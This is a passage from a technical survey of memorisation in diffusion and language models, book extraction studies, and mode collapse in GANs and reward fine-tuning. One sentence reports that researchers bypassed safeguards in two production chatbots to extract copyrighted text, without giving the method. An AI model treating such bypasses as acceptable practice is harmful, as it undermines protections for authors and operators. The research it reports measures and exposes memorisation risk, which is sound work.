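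A larger training set delays copying even when the network sees each picture just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its pictures equally often, and the delay was still proportional to the size of the set. Wider networks produced good pictures sooner and also began to copy sooner, by about the same factor.

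The two-pixel example suggests why copying takes longer. At $\sigma = 1$ the optimal guess rises gently, with a slope of 1 at $x = 0$. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the slope there is 25, and the guess jumps from near −1 to near +1 within a very short distance. Neural networks tend to learn gentle functions before sharp ones. Partway through training, a network given $x = 0.615$ at $\sigma = 0.2$ might output 0.7 instead of the optimal 1. Generation would then end at 0.7, which is not in the training set.

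Favero and colleagues explain why the delay grows with the data. At low noise, the optimal denoiser differs from a smooth one mainly in a small region around each training picture. Each of the $P$ regions contributes only $1/P$ of the loss, so the training signal for fitting it weakens as $P$ grows. They proved a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that resembles some very wide networks. There, the time needed to fit these regions grows at least in proportion to $P$, while the time needed to fit the smooth part does not depend on $P$. They observed the same proportionality when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small set of pictures, and in a diffusion model for text.

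This could also explain the extracted duplicates. A picture with a thousand copies in the training set contributes a thousand times as much to the loss as a picture with one, so by the same argument a network should fit its region about a thousand times sooner. The network could then start copying that picture while it is still far from storing the rest of the data. Having many copies in the training set is different from seeing an ordinary picture many times during training, which the whole-set experiment had ruled out as the cause of the delay.

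Early stopping helps only if there is enough data to learn from. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial grammar that allows 262,144 eight-symbol strings and whose rules can all be learned from about 4,096 examples. With 256 examples, the model produced grammatical strings only once it was copying. With 16,384, over 85% of its strings were grammatical during a long phase before it started to copy. In a harder grammar with too little data, the model learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but never those for the string as a whole. So before a model starts copying, its outputs may be new only because they break rules it has not learned.

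### What the architecture contributes

A network that has not yet fitted the sharp regions around its training pictures could do almost anything between them, so something must lead it to fill the gaps with plausible pictures. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) found evidence that networks fill these gaps consistently. They trained two networks on sets of faces with no picture in common, then started generation in both from the same noise. With up to 100 faces each, the networks reproduced faces from their own training sets, and with 1,000 they produced distorted versions of those faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same new face.

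The two networks had no training pictures in common, so neither could have produced that face by copying. A hundred thousand examples is also far too few to determine an arbitrary distribution over pictures with thousands of pixels, so the networks must have strong inductive biases that happen to suit faces. Favero and colleagues later found similar agreement with only 2,048 faces in each training set, as long as they compared the networks before copying began, although the pictures at that stage were not fully coherent.

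Kadkhodaie and colleagues tried to identify the bias. Given a noisy picture, their networks keep some patterns of pixels and suppress others. The patterns they keep look like waves running along edges and across smooth areas. To test whether these came from the data or the network, they trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns are optimal. The networks still kept some of the wave patterns, and denoised less well as a result. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Transformers, the other common architecture, do not appear to have the wave bias, so it cannot explain why image models in general produce new pictures.

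Kamb and Ganguli's theory makes much more specific predictions. They asked what the optimal denoiser would be if it had two limitations of simple convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the guess for each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. With equivariance alone, the denoiser can produce only shifted copies of whole training pictures. With locality, each patch moves towards some training patch independently of distant patches, producing a mosaic of pieces from different training pictures.

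The smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The unrestricted optimum can produce only those two pictures, but the optimum restricted to local patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify because each pixel shares its colour with five of its eight neighbours, whereas stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with picture size.

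To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the results picture by picture. They took the patch sizes from measurements of trained networks, but the formula needs no training. For the best-matching network on each of four data sets, the median $r^2$, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a picture form without information about how many legs the trousers already have.

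Most larger image models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such model, the match fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the unrestricted optimum. The model often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how.

### Is the question settled?

In their May 2026 position paper, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu argue that this debate should move on. They consider the question of why large diffusion models do not copy largely resolved. Training stops early, and the time at which copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the data set, so a model trained on a large data set would not start to copy within any reasonable length of training. At the rate in Bonnaire's small network, copying would start only after 48 billion steps for the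 160 million pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, although a bigger network would start to copy sooner.

Marion and Wu trained convolutional networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, varying the batch size and learning rate. To count copies, they used a separate network, designed to detect copied images, that turns each picture into a list of numbers. They counted an output as a copy if the similarity between its list and that of the closest training picture exceeded 0.6, where 1 is identical. They dated the start of copying to the point where the loss on new pictures separated from the loss on training pictures.

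Several results confirmed earlier work. Larger training sets gave better pictures and delayed copying in proportion to their size. Larger networks also gave better pictures but began to copy sooner. The ratio of network size to data therefore does not explain these results by itself, since raising it and lowering it can both improve quality. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best pictures a network produced before it began copying.

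The distance between generated and real pictures fell, rose and then fell again during training, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers had expected it to fall until copying began and rise afterwards. In the middle phase, the training loss was already low, but the generated pictures as a group were far from the real ones. The distance followed the same path whether they measured it against training pictures or unseen ones, so overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the double descent. They checked whether the network was learning different noise levels at different times, but found no clear pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, showed no double descent.

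The lack of a gap between the two measurements also means standard quality scores cannot detect copying. Marion and Wu therefore want researchers to study what a network learns before copying begins and where the quality of its pictures comes from. They kept the architecture fixed, so their experiments cannot show how much of that quality is due to the kind of bias Kamb and Ganguli describe.

In February 2026, three months before Marion and Wu, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues still called balancing memorisation and generalisation an open problem in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*. They reduced copying by slightly perturbing the parameters of trained networks. The same month, Dodson and colleagues examined which noise levels give rise to copying. They compared a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which copied in 92.2% of its outputs,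 with one trained on 50,000, which never copied. Replacing the first network with the second only at medium noise levels stopped the copying completely, and the reverse swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping at high or low noise levels made almost no difference.

The copying network was also far from the theoretically optimal denoiser. At very low noise, the optimal denoiser nearly always turns an unseen noisy picture into a training picture, but this network almost never did. It copied because denoising at medium noise levels had already brought its samples close to training pictures. So a network can copy nine times out of ten without learning the optimal denoiser, and a low copying rate does not by itself measure how far a network is from that optimum.

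Counting copies misses some effects of training pictures, and these effects are the strongest reason to doubt that the question is settled. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) compared how diffusion models handle training pictures and unseen ones. Well-performing models denoised their training pictures better, especially at medium noise, and this advantage grew with longer training and larger networks. Kaiser and Kollmann then took half-finished samples during generation and compared the networks' predictions with the 20 most similar training pictures and the 20 most similar unseen ones. On average, the predictions were closer to the training pictures. This bias also grew with training and network size, even though the predictions did not become less similar to the unseen pictures.

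This is compatible with Marion and Wu's explanation of why large models rarely reproduce whole pictures, because none of it requires any single output to be a copy. But it undermines the idea of a clean phase before copying in which the particular training pictures no longer matter. Kaiser and Kollmann cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which generated pictures moved closer to the training data while the loss on unseen data was still improving. Marion and Wu used that loss to date the onset of copying, which would miss this earlier drift.

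It is unclear how much the drift matters. Kaiser and Kollmann tested only models that generate pictures by category, and they do not know how the bias relates to copying in finished pictures or to privacy. When they divided CIFAR-10 into more and more classes and retrained the network each time, its denoising advantage on training pictures grew, probably because each class contained fewer examples. Captions are the extreme case, since many belong to just one picture.

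## Verbatim memorisation in language models

Language models can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, and at least one has reproduced an entire novel almost perfectly. Memorising a passage lowers the cross-entropy loss even if the passage occurs only once, but models can usually reproduce a passage exactly only after training on it many times.

### What the loss rewards when a passage recurs

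Suppose 100 pages in the training data quote the same passage, and 25 other texts start with the same two words but continue differently. After those two words, the loss is lowest when the model gives the passage's third word a probability of 100/125, or 0.8. A few words later, the preceding text appears only in copies of the passage, so the best probability for each remaining word is 1.

Because token probabilities multiply, a model that gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$). At 0.99 per token, the figure is 60.5%. The loss per token falls only from 0.105 to 0.010 nats, but the model becomes 117 times as likely to reproduce the passage. A small change in average loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can reproduce.

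The incentive to memorise weakens as the model approaches perfect recall, but it never disappears. The network gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A passage with 100 copies in the training data contributes this gradient 100 times in each pass. The loss is calculated in the same way for a proverb that everyone would like the model to know and a page of somebody's novel.

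### Measuring memorisation

The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data, and the model continues with the most likely token at each step. The passage counts as memorised if the continuation exactly matches the remaining 50 tokens, about 37 words.

This test gives only a yes or no, although most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact continuation. They did this by multiplying the token probabilities, which avoided generating thousands of samples. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. For a 50-token continuation, that requires an average probability of about 87% per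 token.

Both tests miss copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model had zero probability of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing to within five token edits. This can happen if the model consistently changes a single word.

A match is also weak evidence if the model could have produced the text without memorising it. A model that can add may complete a sum correctly whether or not that sum was in its training data. The cleanest check is counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without the text, as van den Burg and Williams did for images. As *TRAP* (2026) explains, the comparison cancels out everything the models could have learned from the rest of the data, leaving only the effect of the text. But a good estimate requires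 training many models.

Using a single reference model takes less compute and is still informative. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, on Python functions from its training data. OLMo 3 completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, while the reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by OLMo 3 but not by the reference model.

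Researchers can also test one model on texts it has and has not seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When generating the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation occurred simply because the text was predictable. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

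In 2026, researchers disputed how long a match must be to count as evidence of memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning deployed models greatly increased how much text they reproduced from copyrighted books, with coverage of up to 85–90% of a book when matches as short as five words were counted. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that such short matches often occur by chance, that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording, and that the experiments lacked controls to show how often either happened. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. The disagreement is about how much of a book the models have memorised, which cannot be determined from five-word matches.

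### Low averages and whole books

AI companies facing copyright claims have called memorisation a rare bug, often citing low average extraction rates. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether such averages describe individual books. They measured 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, on average, only about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from the collection, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel.

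The table shows, for two novels, the share of the text that falls within at least one 50-token continuation with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim*'s author is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
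| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. Chance cannot explain these results. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the same test on a novel published after the model's training, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above $10^{-15}$.

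A rate of 0.6% is therefore compatible with storing whole works. If the books were equally long, 0.6% of 200,000 would be 1,200 complete books. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in the two Llama models for which the study plots the full range, so the average is a fair guide to a typical book but almost no guide to a particular famous one.

Low extraction can also reflect a weak test. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800 tokens it could reproduce nearly 80%. To measure how much of a book the model predicts better than comparable new prose, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than every passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had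 memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The probability threshold for that book was $10^{-21}$, an average probability of about 38% per token. Producing a passage at that threshold would take some $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model has clearly retained information about such a passage, but nobody could extract it by sampling. Whether this counts as storing the work depends on whether storage requires a recoverable copy or just information that makes the text easier to reconstruct.

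Deployed products have also reproduced books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four systems in August and September 2025, bypassing safeguards in two of them. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Most of their attempts on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text. The systems can't be ranked by these figures because the settings differed between them. Companies have since replaced all four models.

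Models are much less likely to reproduce memorised text in response to ordinary requests than when given the text's true opening. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared these two kinds of prompt. For Comma, an open model, generic prompts led to matches of at least 50 tokens with training text only about 7% as often as true openings did, and more specific prompts about 13% as often. Users may therefore encounter little memorised text even if the model could recite a great deal.

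### How much text fits into a model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage directly by training small models on random data. Each example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits of information. The sequences shared no pattern, so a model could lower its loss only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits each trained model saved when encoding its training data, and enlarged the data set until the saving stopped growing.

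The amount of data memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on transformers trained on random labels, but found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

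If the higher figure held for a model with 70 billion parameters, thousands of times larger than those in the random-data experiment, the model's capacity would be about 250 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, that is less than 0.02 bits per token, so the model could not store most of its data. But a novel of 100,000 tokens, at a high estimate of 3 bits per token, needs only 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity. Average memorisation must therefore be low, but the model would still have room for many famous books.

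Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. With small data sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the data sets grew, the share of training passages the models could complete fell until it nearly equalled the share for unseen passages. The researchers concluded that all successful extraction from a large, deduplicated data set is due to generalisation.

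Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that some of the supposedly unseen passages may have been near-duplicates of the training text, and that a negative result on one test does not carry over to others. The two sets of results also concern different kinds of text. Morris and colleagues removed the repetition that lets a model learn a passage exactly, whereas a novel like *Harry Potter* probably occurs many times in ordinary web data, in full or in quotations.

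### Repetition, model size, training length and the objective

Famous texts differ from obscure ones in more than the number of copies, so observing existing models cannot isolate the effect of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into training data themselves, randomly assigning how many times each appeared, up to 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and the insertions made up less than 0.1% of the data.

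More copies led to more memorisation, but the number needed to detect it depended on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but exact reproduction began to differ only at 16 copies. A model can thus retain something about a passage from fewer copies than it needs to reproduce the passage exactly.

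Larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones in every task. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found the same with random binary sequences, so the advantage does not depend on a better understanding of language. But size alone does not determine how much of a particular book a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, could reproduce 4% and 6%. The much smaller Pythia covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama did, counting only passages that each model could reproduce with a probability of at least 50%.

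Longer training increases memorisation if it repeats the same text, but reduces it if it adds new text, which dilutes the repetitions. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a passage less well than one trained on 100 billion, even though both corpora contained the same number of copies. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted the same texts only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them throughout training.

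Models also get better at memorising as they train. Nguyen and colleagues found that their transformers' speed at learning new random sequences grew as a power of training time. After enough training, even a one-layer network could learn a 100-bit sequence from a few exposures. Forgetting may not change in the same way, since *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) measured similar retention times after 5 billion and 500 billion tokens.

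Even so, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did much of its memorisation early in training. This fits the *Hubble* results if the memorised passages kept appearing in the training data, since each new copy would have refreshed what the model had learned.

All these experiments use next-token prediction, so they cannot show how much the objective contributes to memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two 3-billion-parameter models that differ only in their training objective. One predicted all text from left to right. For the book excerpts and half of the ordinary web text, the other predicted a missing middle section from the text before and after it. Each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times, and the second model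 saw it cut in a different place each time.

The two models did equally well on standard benchmarks. Given 100 tokens of an excerpt, the left-to-right model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 exactly in 3,279 cases, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in-the-middle model. At 128 repetitions, the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced more of these 32-token spans, but the left-to-right model still reproduced more 50-token spans. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that repeating a passage in one fixed order concentrates probability on long exact continuations, while varying the cuts spreads it over partial ones. Both models minimised cross-entropy, so the experiment measures the effect of what a model predicts, and from what context, but not the effect of cross-entropy itself.

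### Is memorisation a failure of generalisation?

Memorising a well-known quotation lowers a language model's loss on new documents, because other people will quote it again. Memorising a page from the middle of a novel helps only if the new data contain that page. Verbatim memorisation can therefore be good generalisation or overfitting, depending on which texts recur.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued more generally that accurate prediction requires memorising even some examples that turn out to be useless. The argument concerns classifiers, such as a program that names the bird in a photograph. The photographs fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from one angle. A few groups are common, but most are rare, and many appear only once in the training set.

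If a training set contains only one photograph from some group, and its label can't be inferred from the other examples, a classifier can get it right only by memorising it. Memorising it helps with new photographs if the group makes up around $1/n$ of all photographs, where $n$ is the size of the training set, because similar ones are then likely to come up again. If the group is far rarer, memorising it has almost no benefit. One example isn't enough to tell how common its group is, so a classifier that ignores all one-off examples will also miss the useful ones.

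To calculate the cost, let $\alpha$ be the unknown frequency of a group. The expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Feldman proved that each one-off example the classifier gets wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error on new data. He considers a case with 50,000 groups and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common group is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and $\tau_1$ is at least $0.47/n$. Failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the expected error, which would otherwise be around 15% at best. If nearly all groups were common, the added error would be negligible.

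Experiments support the argument for image classifiers. Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data noticeably reduced accuracy, and that many of these examples helped the model classify similar rare images in the test set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

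However, the theorem is about labels, which contain much less information than a passage of text. If a village's founding date occurs once in the training data, a language model has to remember the date to predict it in a new document, but not the sentence in which the date appeared. Feldman cites later work by Brown and colleagues, who showed that for some natural data distributions, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising information about whole examples. This comes closer to memorising exact wording, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical data sets.

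Feldman's argument also concerns examples seen once, whereas exact recall mostly comes from repetition. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, when a model appears to have memorised text after one exposure, the text is often a template or common phrase that the model can reconstruct. Feldman's argument is therefore a better explanation of why a good model must retain rare facts than of why Llama can recite *Harry Potter*.

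*Hubble* provides some direct evidence that language models can learn facts without memorising exact wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased versions of each invented biography instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply the personal details. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases supplied these details more accurately from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

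Removing exact recall from a trained model is harder. *Position* describes experiments in which researchers transferred internal activity between models to find what produces memorised tokens. More than half of the transfers that produced such tokens relied only on components the model uses for language in general. This may be why attempts to make a model forget particular passages often damage the rest of its writing.

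## Mode collapse in adversarial and reward-based training

Cross-entropy penalises a model heavily for leaving out any of its training data. Adversarial training and reward-based fine-tuning lack this penalty, and both tend to produce models with narrow outputs. The optimum of adversarial training is the full data distribution, but training often fails to reach it. Reward-based fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs even when it reaches its optimum, because that optimum can put nearly all the probability on a few outputs.

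### Adversarial training

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output, such as a picture. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained both networks on one formula:

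$$\min_G \max_D V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ by assigning high probabilities to real pictures and low ones to generated pictures. It adjusts the generator to lower $V$ by producing pictures to which the discriminator assigns high probabilities.

Suppose a picture $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the data and $q(x)$ under the generator. It contributes $p \log D + q \log(1-D)$ to $V$, and this is greatest at $D = p/(p+q)$. Putting that discriminator back into the formula gives

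$$V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to their midpoint. It is zero only when $p = q$. So if the discriminator is always the best possible one, the generator does best by matching the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for everything.

For example, suppose half the data are cats and half are dogs. If the generator produces only cats, the discriminator has $D(\text{cat}) = 1/3$ and $D(\text{dog}) = 1$, which gives $V = -0.95$. Producing half of each gives $V = -1.39$, which is lower and therefore better for the generator.

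The result changes if the discriminator is frozen. The generator then affects only the second term, the average of $\log(1 - D)$ over its own outputs. It minimizes this average by always producing the output with the highest $D$, just as a model whose samples are scored by a fixed distribution does best by always producing the top-scoring output. If the generator produces only cats and the discriminator is frozen at $D(\text{dog}) = 1$, the best generator switches to producing only dogs. The best discriminator for that generator has $D(\text{dog}) = 1/3$ and $D(\text{cat}) = 1$, so the best generator switches back to only cats. If the discriminator outputs 1/2 for both, every mixture of cats and dogs gives the same $V$, so training the generator against it does not favour an even split.

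In practice, GAN training alternates small updates to the generator and discriminator instead of fully training each in response to the other. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe each generator step as a partial collapse towards a single point. They trained a GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring, and its generator moved from cluster to cluster, never covering more than one at a time. When they changed the generator's update to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next ten steps, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

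On a harder test, with 1,000 possible combinations of three handwritten digits, the same change raised the number produced from about 31 to 327. With a discriminator twice as large, it raised the number from 628 to 817. The variety of outputs therefore depends on both the training procedure and the size of the discriminator.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives further evidence that the objective's optimum does not cause mode collapse. GANs collapsed even when they were designed to minimise an approximation of KL(data || model), which penalises omissions heavily, instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to which researchers often attributed collapse. Total collapse was rare in practice. More often, a generator produced many pictures with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

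Mode collapse can also occur without poor training dynamics, because the proof that the optimum is varied assumes a discriminator of unlimited power. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, cite a theoretical result that with a discriminator of limited size, a generator can come close to the best possible value of the objective while leaving out most of the data. Such a generator can produce only a limited number of distinct pictures, roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size.

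Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to test whether this happens in practice. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Similarly, if a sample of $s$ pictures has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator probably produces only about $s^2$ different pictures. A GAN trained on some 200,000 photographs of celebrities had an even chance of producing a near-duplicate in a sample of about 400, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generator lacked variety but was not copying its training data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator, variety grew roughly in proportion before levelling off.

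These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since diffusion models have become the main image generators and later GANs reduced mode collapse. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) adopted an objective that compares each generated picture with a real one. The classic objective judges real and generated pictures separately, so the generator can improve its score by moving all its pictures just across a single boundary between real and fake. On a test with 1,000 digit combinations, the paired objective covered all 1,000 and the classic one covered 693, with the same penalties added to both to keep training stable. The paired objective was not enough by itself, since training diverged under either objective without the penalty on generated pictures.

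### The optimum of reward-based fine-tuning

In reward-based fine-tuning, a model $\pi$ starts as a copy of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and each output $y$ that it generates receives a reward $R(y)$. The reward may come from a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

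The first term is the average reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a model that answers prompts, the same formula applies to each prompt separately.

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one:

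$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal model $\pi^*$ multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

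Suppose someone asks a model which fruit to put in a pie, and the reward is slightly lower for apple than for pear or quince:

| | Apple | Pear | Quince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 57.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.007% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

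As the penalty weakens, apple goes from the most common answer to about one in 15,000 answers, although its reward is only a tenth lower. Pear and quince have equal rewards, so pear stays exactly three times as likely as quince, as in the reference model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to ask whether the usual objective has a varied optimum at all. They worked with the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, in which $Z$ cancels:

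$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a common setting, the optimum makes the higher-reward output $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other, a ratio that few reward functions are accurate enough to justify.

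If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the outputs keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usually the case in mathematics training, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, so an unusual correct solution never becomes more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse, but the imbalance was already in the reference model. If the reference model gives several correct solutions similar probabilities, so does the optimum.

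When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, one value of $\beta$ makes two outputs equally likely. In the paper's example, one good output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two become equally likely at

$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.132$$

At $\beta = 0.15$, the more familiar output is about 1.3 times as likely as the better-rewarded one. At 0.10, the better-rewarded output is about 1.8 times as likely as the familiar one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Only a narrow range of $\beta$ keeps both outputs, and when there are many good outputs, no single value will generally balance them all.

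### Is a nonzero probability enough?

Some researchers think the KL penalty protects against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and points out that any output with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. It concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

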